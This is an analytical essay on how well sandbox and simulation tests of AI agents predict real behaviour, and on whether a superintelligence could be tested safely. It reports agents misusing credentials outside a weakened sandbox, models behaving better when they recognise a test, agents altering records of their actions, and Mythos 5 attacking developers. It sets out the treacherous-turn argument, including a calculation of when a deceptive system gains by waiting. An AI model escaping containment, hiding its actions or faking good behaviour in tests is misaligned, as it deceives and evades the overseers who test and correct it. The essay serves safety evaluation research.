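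Evaluators can deliberately test the situations that worry them most, but the rates of misbehaviour they measure will then be higher than in ordinary use. Anthropic's Siren, described in the Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*, is a test of this type. Its designers deliberately weakened a sandbox's containment and gave agents some tasks they could not complete with the materials inside. They placed useful files and passwords outside, along with notes that urged the agents to hurry but gave them no permission to leave.

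Across 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5 misused what it found outside the sandbox in 25.8% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, Mythos 5.2 in 1.6% and the newer Claude 5.5 models in 0.6%. Anthropic then told the agents where the sandbox ended, gave them six clear rules and provided a way to report security weaknesses. Mythos 5's rate dropped to 0.1%, and the other five models had no misuse. The safeguards also reduced the number of tasks that two of the models completed by about 9%.

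Mythos 5 looked either very unsafe or almost perfectly safe, depending on its instructions and on whether it had a proper way to raise a problem. Neither result predicts how it would behave for a customer who writes vague instructions but has a secure sandbox. Anthropic cautions that the results don't reflect real-world risk, because it made the sandboxes easy to leave.

The models' ranking may be more informative than the rates. Mythos 5 did twice as badly as Mythos 5.1 in Siren, and nearly three times as badly in Anthropic's replication of the AISI incident. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the newer model is less likely to go out of bounds under pressure, although the agreement between the tests is only weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, because both were simulations by the same developer.

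Siren's value may also decline with use. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic is adding Siren to its pre-release checks. If the company keeps adjusting models until they pass, it may end up with models that do well in Siren but not outside it. To guard against this, Singh and colleagues recommend changing or withholding some scenarios and comparing scores on the public and private ones.

### Models that recognise a test

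Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. It makes test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Running more tests doesn't fix this, because a model that recognises every test can behave well in all of them and still behave badly outside them.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which from real use. Given one random test and one random real case, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time and the human comparison group 92%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models and people found it easier to spot a test when an agent was using tools than in ordinary chat, which is a problem for testing agents in sandboxes.

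Those models were from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at identifying tests. But the researchers asked the models directly, and a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working.

A joint study by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert action before it acted. Across 26 tests unlike those in training, its rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also said more often in its reasoning that it was being tested, and further experiments indicated that this recognition alone lowered the rate. The training probably made the model more honest, but an unknown part of the thirtyfold reduction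 may disappear outside tests.

If an agent recognises a fraction *q* of tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining runs count as evidence, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)). For 300 clean runs, the bound is 1% if the agent never recognises a test and 10% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises them all, the runs give no bound. Evaluators rarely know *q*, so they usually can't apply this correction.

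Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no serious misalignment, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a published safety report) for the model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The newer Claude models that misbehaved in Anthropic's replication had first correctly called it a simulation. They may have treated the exercise as a game and might not have misbehaved towards a real target. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test awareness by always assuming that models behave worse outside tests.

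### Better disguises and a look inside

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by removing invented names, empty inboxes and other signs of an artificial setting, or by starting from records of real conversations. They also need better simulated users. Language models that play users sometimes begin to act as the assistant, which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test and spoils the run.

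Making a test more realistic also doesn't show evaluators when it is realistic enough. They could learn more by varying the realism. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, and the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence of a real target was unambiguous, so doubt about whether it was in a test seems to explain little of its bad behaviour. If a model instead behaved much better in the obviously artificial version, evaluators would have good reason to distrust its good behaviour there.

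Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's 2025 system card, Anthropic looked for patterns of internal activity associated with recognising artificial scenarios, then suppressed them during tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of those tests. This suggests that some of its good conduct depended on noticing the test, and gives evaluators a rough idea of how much.

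Suppressing the patterns a model uses to recognise a test may also disrupt its other processing, so the model could behave worse for that reason rather than because it no longer recognises the test. To check for this, researchers need to suppress unrelated patterns and compare the results. They may also miss some of the relevant patterns and wrongly believe that the model can no longer recognise the test.

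Examining a model's internal activity helps only when the model is pretending to behave well. If a customer-service agent sincerely follows the rules in every situation the evaluators created, its internal activity should look honest, but it might still lie to the first customer who threatens to cancel. To find that failure, evaluators need to test the agent with a customer who threatens to cancel.

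### From simulation to the field

The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts real behaviour is to compare the two, but few people have done this for AI agents. Singh and colleagues graded families of physical and industrial test environments, which come from fields with much longer experience of simulation. None received a strong grade for evidence that results carry over to the real world, though the grades are the researchers' own judgements.

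In robotics, a project called SIMPLER runs robot control programs on paired real and simulated tasks and checks whether the simulator ranks the programs in the same order as reality. If the rankings match, a developer can use the simulator to choose between two programs without assuming that a 70% success rate in simulation means 70% in reality. The check covers only the kinds of task in the study, and it doesn't establish whether simulation can predict other things, such as whether a robot is safe in contact with people.

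The nearest equivalent for language-model agents is a pair of projects about running a small shop. In Vending-Bench (2025), the company Andon Labs gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agents set prices and emailed suppliers played by a language model, while a formula determined sales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human tester, though every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

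In Project Vend, also in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and it once claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer.

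The comparison is imperfect because the models were different and the shop ran only once. But several of the failures point to a gap in the simulation, whose customers could buy or not buy but couldn't haggle, joke or ask for special treatment. Vending-Bench results would have given some evidence of how well the agent could manage stock, but none of how easily people could talk it into a bad deal. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that evaluators have to validate the part of a simulation that a claim depends on.

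The 2026 incidents also allow behaviour in the field to be compared with behaviour in simulation. Mythos 5 attacked both real and simulated developers. This is fairly good evidence that the simulations reproduce whatever prompted the attack, but it doesn't show how often attacks occur.

A proper study would pair simulated conversations with real ones about the same complaints and compare how often the agent lied. Researchers would need about 2,300 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of telling a 1% lie rate from a 2% one. The unsanctioned actions in Anthropic's first search occurred in one run in 23,500, and for behaviour that rare, researchers would need about 70,000 real runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. An office shop can't supply that many, and a company with a large deployment could do so only after release, when any failures the tests had missed would affect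 real customers.

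## Can a superintelligence be tested safely and truthfully inside a closed environment?

People could probably learn a lot by testing systems somewhat more capable than today's in a closed environment. But the better a system understands its testers, the weaker the evidence its good behaviour provides that it is safe, even if containment were perfect. A more famous argument, that a reliable check for harm is mathematically impossible, is correct within its limits but matters less for testing.

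### Chalmers's leakproof world

In 2010 Chalmers argued that people should first create advanced AI inside a virtual world. He had in mind a process in which each AI system designs a slightly better one until the result is a superintelligence. If the early systems had bodies in the physical world, they could harm people directly and would compete with them for space and energy. In a virtual world, they could do as they liked without acting on ours. People could watch them in many surroundings and give them access to the real world only if they seemed benign.

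Chalmers had presented the idea in a talk the year before. According to dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to AI beyond the human level. Such systems would therefore develop in the virtual world, and people would test them there too. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", in which nothing inside the virtual world could affect anything outside it.

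He then argued that a truly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the systems to learn anything from them, and what those people see affects what they do.

Reducing the output doesn't remove this problem. Suppose the testers see only a single light, which turns green if an automatic scorer finds that the system behaved well and red if it doesn't. If they release the system on green and keep it inside on red, its behaviour determines what happens in the outside world. If they would do the same thing either way, they have no reason to run the test. So any test that informs a decision gives the system some influence over that decision.

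Chalmers therefore wanted to limit the information going in as well. The designers would avoid talking to the systems, keep information about people away from them, and remove hints that anyone had designed their world. He still thought a superintelligence that wanted to get out would almost certainly succeed, and that worry applies to every proposal in this section. But he kept the leakproof world as an ideal to approximate, because it was more likely to work with the early, weaker systems and was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies.

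### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's best-known objection to sandbox testing is that good behavior in the sandbox can persuade people to release a dangerous system. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines a future in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sandbox, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. The group releases it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong.

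As an argument against approving a system because it behaved well in a sandbox, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the test, and its makers would object if they knew what it was.
2. The system knows that it is being tested, and that its makers will release it only if it behaves well.
3. It is skilled enough to work out what its makers want to see, and to keep its real goal hidden from them.
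4. It could achieve its goal much better after release than inside the sandbox.
5. It will therefore behave well in the sandbox.
6. A system with good goals will also behave well in the sandbox.
7. So good behaviour in the sandbox doesn't tell the makers which kind of system they have.

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes Bostrom's conclusion that good behavior in a closed environment can't distinguish friendly systems from unfriendly ones, because behaving well there is useful to both.

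The argument is strongest if the system never slips. Suppose the makers think there is a 20% chance that their system has a harmful hidden goal, and that a system with good goals would always pass their tests. How much a pass should reassure them depends on how often the tests would catch a harmful system:

| Chance that the tests catch a harmful system | Chance that a system that passes is harmful |
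|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

In the first row, the makers have learned nothing. But a failed test would be informative in every row, so the argument is not a reason to ignore bad behaviour or stop testing.

The argument also doesn't show that a turn is likely. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog that examined Bostrom's chapter, treats the argument as his reply to an obvious criticism of his wider case that superintelligence would by default be catastrophic. That reply only requires a turn to be possible, but someone deciding whether to release a particular system needs to know how likely a turn is, which depends on the premises.

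### Which premises have evidence?

The second premise, that the system knows about the test, has the most evidence. Current models can often tell a test from real use, and at least some behave better when they detect a test. Few of them need subtle clues to do this, because developers publish descriptions of their tests and models learn from published text.

Some evidence suggests that AI models have some skill at hiding their actions. In the 2026 incidents, a few agents altered records of what they had done, though investigators found the changes. Because successful hiding would go undetected, these failed attempts don't rule out that some models hide things well.

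The long-term goal has the least evidence. The agents in those incidents broke rules to finish their current task, and the investigators didn't trace their conduct to a longer-term plan. A model that recognises tests but has no such plan may still behave worse outside them, because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. That would be a serious fault, but people would be much more likely to notice and correct it after release, because the model wouldn't be trying to stop them.

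No known system clearly meets all of these conditions. That is less reassuring for superintelligence than for present models, because a superintelligence would almost by definition have the necessary skill and would probably recognise most tests. The dispute is therefore mainly about goals. If training produces systems with goals that don't extend beyond the current task, the argument's first premise is false. But developers have commercial reasons to build systems that can pursue a project for years, and a system developing a drug over five years needs a goal that outlasts any test. The first premise would then hold if that goal differed from what the developers intended.

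Even a system that meets every condition might not wait. Suppose it has a chance *p* of getting what it wants by acting against its makers now, and a chance *q* if it acts after release. Let *r* be the chance that its makers release it with its goal unchanged. Waiting is the better choice only if

*r* × *q* > *p*

With *p* at 1%, *q* at 90% and *r* at 50%, waiting gives the system a 45% chance of success, so it should wait. But if its makers retrain or replace almost every system they test, *r* might be 1%. Waiting would then give it a 0.9% chance, and it would do slightly better by acting immediately. It would probably fail, and the testers would see the attempt. Frequent retraining could therefore expose some systems that would otherwise have hidden.

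Bostrom anticipated part of this reply. A system may not mind being shut down if it expects its makers to replace it with one with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in a way that gives engineers false confidence in the next design. *r* must then include the chance of releasing any successor with the same goal, and could be high even if no single system survives for long.

He also describes a turn that needs no deception. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money, so it does both. Once it is capable enough, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please him more reliably. It had no plan to hide before then, so testers could catch this failure only by giving it the option, or a convincing imitation of it, before it found the option itself.

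### The computability argument

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) assume a perfect sandbox, where experts can study a superintelligence without any danger. They conclude that even then, no algorithm could correctly determine in every case whether a superintelligence is harmless.

The proof depends on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can solve it for all programs and inputs. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. The program would run forever if it was forecast to stop and stop if it was forecast to run forever, so the predictor would be wrong either way.

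Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would amount to such a predictor:

1. Suppose there is a program, *Harm*, that can examine any program and input and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*, and suppose you want to know whether *T* stops on *I*.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something that is certain to harm people.
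4. *T* can't hurt anyone while it is sealed off, and the harmful action comes only after *T* has stopped. So *HaltHarm* harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
5. Use *Harm* to examine *HaltHarm*, without running it. If the verdict is "harmful", *T* stops. If it is "harmless", *T* never stops.
6. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so *Harm* would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, *Harm* can't exist.

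Alfonseca and colleagues connect this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A guarantee about the superintelligence would then require a guarantee about every program it might run.

### Replies to the proof

The proof is valid, but it concerns all possible programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), compares it to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, which doesn't stop anyone from proving Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers can often prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, accepts that the proof covers only the general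 case of arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues could answer that a superintelligence is a special case because it might run arbitrary programs itself. CSER replies that its makers could design it not to, and that it would have little use for most such programs. A system trying to cure a disease, for example, would choose programs that are likely to finish and to help with the disease. But CSER concedes that a system can be predictable in principle and too complex to predict in practice. This fairly describes today's large models, whose developers did not design them so that their behavior could be proved.

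A checker can also avoid the contradiction by being cautious. Alfonseca and colleagues define successful control as blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. A cautious checker instead approves only the programs it can prove harmless and blocks the rest. It can block *HaltHarm* whether or not *T* stops, so its verdict no longer reveals anything about *T* and the proof fails at step 5.

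Such checkers exist, since one that blocks every program would qualify. It is harder to build one that approves any useful program. One approach is to check how a program is built rather than everything it might do. For example, a checker can approve a program after establishing that it contains no instruction for sending messages. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification already works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that it could work for a superintelligence, because the problems people would want it to solve, such as epidemics and climate change, are too open-ended for such restrictions. The proof doesn't establish this claim about usefulness.

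The third reply is to limit how long a program runs. If *T* may take at most a million steps, running it for that many steps shows whether it stops in time, so the halting problem no longer applies. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input has *L* bits, testers could in principle try all 2^*L* inputs and judge every output.

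In practice, no one could test every possible input. An input of 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, has roughly 2 × 10^90 possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a safe default. This takes much less computation, but the defaults make the system less useful.

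Agents run a model repeatedly and act on its outputs, which makes it harder to guarantee that they will stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the work, that such a loop may never stop even though each pass through the model does. Limiting the total number of steps guarantees that the loop stops, but it doesn't limit the consequences, since an agent that runs for a minute can send a message whose effects last for years. Somebody still has to judge whether each output is acceptable, and Melo and colleagues recognise that defining this judgement is the main difficulty.

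In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that limits of this kind give only a local guarantee. He accepts that people could, in principle, verify one fixed, finite system. But an advanced AI may rewrite itself, and he proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped evolving.

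This proof has the same limitation as the one by Alfonseca and colleagues: it covers all possible changes, but some changes are easy to check. For example, a system that never sends money will still never send money if the only change is a filter that blocks some of its outputs. Developers could also forbid a system from changing itself without a new test. Gumbau Mezquita's result is still a useful warning to anyone who plans to test a system once and then let it keep learning.

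The computability argument rules out a perfect check that works on every system, which sandbox testers don't claim to have. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, in the best case, approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small but never zero. People accept that kind of risk from aircraft and medicines, though the stakes are higher with superintelligence. The treacherous turn is a bigger problem for testers, because it could make even approximate evidence worthless for the one system they need to decide about.

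### Testing weaker systems first

Testers might avoid the treacherous turn by relying on systems that are too weak to carry it out. They could study how behaviour changes as each generation of AI becomes more capable, then estimate how the next will behave. Chalmers suggested something similar, a "cautious" intelligence explosion in which the first advanced systems are strongly averse to creating successors. People could then examine each generation before deciding whether to build another.

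The strongest objection is that the trend may reverse when it matters most. If four generations of a model misbehave in 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of tests, a tester who extends the trend will expect 0.5% from the fifth. But the rates could be falling because each generation behaves better than the last, or only because each is better at recognising what the testers want. The fifth generation is probably fairly safe in the first case, but in the second it might be the most dangerous so far despite having the best test results.

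Testers can try to tell these cases apart by measuring the skills that hiding requires. They could train a weak model to conceal a harmless but forbidden goal, then ask a separate team to find it. If the team keeps succeeding with each new generation of models, the developer can place some trust in its method, and if the team begins to fail, the developer has a reason to stop. But a model trained to hide a goal may do so quite differently from one that developed its goal by itself, so success with the first is only moderate evidence that the method would work on the second.

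Smaller increases in skill between generations would also help, though they wouldn't eliminate the problem. If there is a level of skill at which a system can fool its testers, some generation will be the first to reach it. If the increases are small, that generation will be only just skilled enough and will probably make mistakes that give it away, but after a large increase it may be well past that level before anyone tests it.

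The order in which a system gains dangerous abilities also matters. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, lists two thresholds beyond which a system has less reason to cooperate: the ability to take what it wants by force and the ability to resist being shut down or changed. If systems learn to fool testers well before they reach either threshold, people may release a bad system but can still correct their mistake. If systems reach the thresholds first, tests might reveal the danger, but people might no longer be able to act on it. Nobody knows which order to expect, and it may differ between systems.

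Whatever the order of testing, the last system people test will differ in some way from the next one they build. Applying the test results to the next system requires extrapolation, and evidence about the weaker system can't show how large the difference is. The same problem arises when a system keeps learning after its release, even if no one builds a new model.

### A world that hides the real one

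Jacob Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) challenges the assumption that the system knows it is being tested. He proposes raising AI agents inside a "simbox", a simulated world whose inhabitants never learn that it is a simulation and ideally lack even the concepts needed to suspect it. The agents would have no reason to deceive their testers because they wouldn't know the testers exist.

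The agents would grow up in small societies, where they would learn, cooperate and compete. Panels of human judges would watch them, with access to their thoughts and memories, and score how well they served the interests of others. The agents would never see the scores. In the most advanced tests, one agent would win enormous power over its world, perhaps through magic. It could then either give up its own life to revive and empower all the other agents, or keep its power permanently while they stayed dead. Cannell sees this as a stand-in for the choice a superintelligence might face about people.

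This test is more ambitious than watching a system answer questions politely, because it examines what an agent does after it has won, which is when Bostrom's system would turn against humans. Cannell points out that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and argues that advanced AI is too dangerous to test any other way.

The most serious difficulty is that the agents would have to be developed differently from today's leading models. Those models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including discussions of AI, sandboxes and treacherous turns, so it is too late to keep them ignorant of these ideas. Cannell expected advanced AI to come from brain-like systems that learn by living in an environment, and thought the design behind current language models was unlikely to reach human-level intelligence in its existing form. His proposal would be easier to apply if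 he is right, but developers have gone much further with language models since he wrote.

An agent raised in ignorance of the real world would also be of little use. Even if it were kind, brave and brilliant, it would know only the human diseases, laws and languages that its makers had put into its world. To make it useful, they would have to teach it about the real world, including that its whole life had been a test. This knowledge would change the agent in an important way, and the test can't show whether its kindness would survive.

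The scores could also influence the agents indirectly. Each agent doesn't know about its judges, but the designers use the judges' scores to choose which designs to develop further. Over many rounds, this may favor designs that produce whatever the judges like to see, which might differ from real concern for others. The designers could reduce this risk by reserving some worlds and judges for a final check. But only one agent wins each world, so each world provides only one observation of the final choice. By the rule of three, 300 worlds without a selfish winner would show only that fewer than about 1% of winners choose selfishly in worlds like those.

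Running 300 rich worlds would take a lot of computing power. Cannell estimated that an early human-level system would need about 100 to 1,000 high-end graphics processors, the chips commonly used to run AI. A cluster of 1,000 could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at once, but only if they shared most of their skills and memories. An agent surrounded by near-copies of itself is a poor subject for a test of altruism, since helping them may be close to helping itself. Cannell suggests spreading the copies over separate worlds, which leaves fewer agents in each. Simpler worlds would allow more runs, but would reveal less about behaviour in a world as complicated as ours.

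Testing agents this way also raises an ethical problem if they are conscious. Chalmers wrote that switching off a virtual world full of conscious systems would be a form of genocide, and suggested slowing it down instead. A simbox would also make its inhabitants struggle to survive, and most of them would lose. Cannell proposes copying the losers out at the end and letting them choose which of the winners' worlds to live in, partly because their choices would be another measure of how well each winner had behaved. The designers would then have to keep those worlds running.

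### Limiting the system to narrow questions

People could also keep a superintelligence inside a closed environment and ask it questions. Researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. Alfonseca and colleagues report that even an oracle could manipulate people through open-ended answers, and that Yampolskiy suggested allowing it to answer only yes or no.

A sequence of *k* yes-or-no answers can take only 2^*k* forms. With ten questions there are 1,024 possible sequences, so people could decide in advance how they would respond to each one and confirm that no response would be disastrous. They couldn't do this for a page of ordinary text, which can take more forms than anyone could list.

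But the same limit makes the oracle less useful. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one molecule from a list of about a million, which might be very valuable to a drug company. They also let the oracle choose which molecule, and the company may not know why it chose that one. A complete design for a new machine might take many thousands of answers, which would give the oracle almost as much freedom as writing the design out. Chalmers's problem also applies here, because the answers are useful only to the extent that they change what people do.

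The arrangement works best when people can check an answer much more easily than they could have found it. If mathematicians ask for a proof in a formal language and a simple, trusted program checks every step, they can rely on the proof even if the oracle is hostile. Laboratory trials can check a drug in a similar way, though they are slower and might miss a harm that takes years to appear. For a question such as how to reorganise an economy, people would have little way to check the oracle's answer.

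Narrow questions also make a poor test because, like a restricted set of tools, they keep the system from doing most of what testers are worried about. Ten thousand correct proofs would show that an oracle is good at mathematics, but a company thinking of giving the same system money, tools and a five-year project would still not know whether to trust it.

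## Who would share a testing platform, and what would sharing change?

Government institutes already share software for testing AI, and several have run tests together. Developers are more guarded about access to their unreleased models, and shared sites for testing the most advanced systems are mostly still proposals. Each kind of sharing is a separate decision, since two institutes can use the same program without seeing each other's results, and a developer can let outsiders examine a model that never leaves its own computers. Sharing would make tests easier to compare and check, but it could also let one mistake spoil many tests.

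### Software

AISI gives away Inspect, a program for writing and running tests of AI models. Groups that use it don't have to build their own, and they record data such as messages and tool use in the same way, which makes their results easier to compare.

Each group still runs Inspect on its own machines, with its own models and settings. If one group leaves an internet connection open by mistake, the other groups' setups aren't affected. A bug in Inspect itself would reach everyone who had installed the same version, but the fix would reach them too.

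Software is also easier to share than institutions are. When a network of government institutes jointly tested AI agents' hacking skills, it used a version of a benchmark that a US government centre had prepared, although the United States was not among the listed participants.

### Procedures

That joint exercise is the best current example of shared procedures, where groups agree on what to test and how to score it. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which were run by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, Britain and the European Commission. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and AISI led the hacking tests. The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about the scores, and their report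 doesn't name the models.

The group led by Singapore took most of its tasks from public benchmarks and translated them from English into eight languages, including Hindi, Kiswahili and Korean. Each language had 156 tasks. In some, the user asked the agent to do something harmful, such as retrieving another person's chat history. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to send money or private data to a stranger. All the tools were imitations, so no real money or data could move.

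One model passed an average of 46% of the tasks and the other 23%. A low pass rate is only partly a sign of danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent request or by failing to use the tools. In English, roughly 30% of the innocent tasks ended in an execution failure. With 156 tasks, a gap of less than about ten percentage points between two languages could easily be due to chance.

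The results on scoring are more useful. Two other models judged each run, and people then scored the same runs. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless.

Errors of this size can change a conclusion. Suppose people pass 72 of 156 runs, or 46%. If a judge wrongly passes 30 of the runs that people failed and wrongly fails nine that they passed, it disagrees with them on only a quarter of the runs but reports a pass rate of 60%. An institute that relied on the judge alone would think the agent much safer than it was. Human scores are not a perfect standard either, because the scorers disagreed over questions such as whether an agent may send a doctor personal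 data without making it anonymous.

The simulated tools also caused problems. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept some ordinary search commands, so agents that used the real site's conventions failed. In at least seven of the English runs, the agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation.

AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested the hacking skills of two openly available models on two public puzzle sets, Cybench and InterCode. They ran each puzzle ten times and varied settings such as the tools, the instructions and the amount of text a model could process. The models' success depended more on the puzzle set than on any of these settings.

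It helps to vary a setting before blaming it for a model's failures. One model had used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the allowance made almost no difference because the model was using it on approaches that didn't work.

The hacking tests also cast some doubt on the fraud and leakage results. One model solved 45 of the 79 InterCode puzzles in some attempts but not in others. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how a model performs on an individual task, but the fraud and leakage tests used only one run per model in each language.

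### Access

A developer that wants an independent opinion has to give outsiders access to its model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide this into access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

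| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Examples of what the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it requests and read its answers | The model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update |
| AL2 | Also train it further and see some of its internal workings | How the developer ran its own tests | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | Examine and change its internal workings in full | Complete internal test reports | A release that depends on the result |

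Deeper access can save evaluators a lot of work. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 times, an evaluator who can only send requests may need thousands of them to see it. An evaluator who can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate the chance of that answer from a single request, at least if the answer is short. Evaluators with access to the model's internals can also look for abilities that don't appear in its answers.

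Time may matter just as much. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but rarely enough to design a new test, fix it when it breaks and run it again.

An outside evaluator who arrives shortly before a release also misses what the developer did with its models earlier. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluators to test systems before developers use them internally, or placing evaluators inside some companies. They compare this to how American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief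 scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

The Hugging Face attack supports their suggestion. An unreleased research model was behind much of the attack, and a check tied to a product launch might never have covered it. The outside investigators came only afterwards. An evaluator already working at the company could have asked about the early warnings while agents were still running, if the company's rules allowed such questions.

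According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models. How much this achieves will depend on what the evaluators are allowed to see and publish, and on who can dismiss them. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to see its risks as the company does. Regulators could reduce this danger by moving evaluators between companies, but the evaluators would carry knowledge from one company to the next.

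Charnock and colleagues recognise that problem, warning that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Irregular, a security contractor formerly called Pattern Labs, has already tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a contractor that has seen several companies' models is also better placed to notice when one of them is unusual.

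The more serious danger is that someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage this risk with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised visits and records of everything an evaluator opens. They are probably right about most leaks, but a developer can't recall a copied model, whereas a bank can change its plans if its auditor leaks a document.

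### Facilities

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the US Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing their most advanced systems, and hand over the weights on request. Those who broke the rules would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. The department is a plausible host because its national laboratories have very large computers and long experience of secret work.

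Chan and colleagues make a narrower suggestion, that policymakers consider requiring some tests and uses of AI systems that automate AI research to take place in isolated environments, such as air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any outside network. This would make it harder for anyone to steal the systems' weights and for the systems to act in the outside world. But a developer could meet this requirement in its own building without sharing anything.

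For AI systems that might be able to carry out months of AI research, it may be more practical for outside inspectors to watch a test in a sealed part of the developer's data centre. Testing for this ability takes as much computing power as the research itself, which the developer already has and a government would have to build or rent. But the inspectors would then depend on the developer's equipment and staff, so they would need some way to confirm that the test area was really sealed and that the model inside was the one the company meant to use.

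The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, goes much further. It would be a single, highly secure international institution, supported by its member states, and the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would remove the commercial rivalry that makes developers reluctant to share. But it would also remove most of the independence that makes outside testing valuable, unless the member states assigned testing to people who didn't answer to the consortium's developers.

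Its authors set aside the question of whether governments would agree to the necessary ban on everyone else. President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would completely reject any globalist plan to control AI, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). Without American participation, an international site would lack the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

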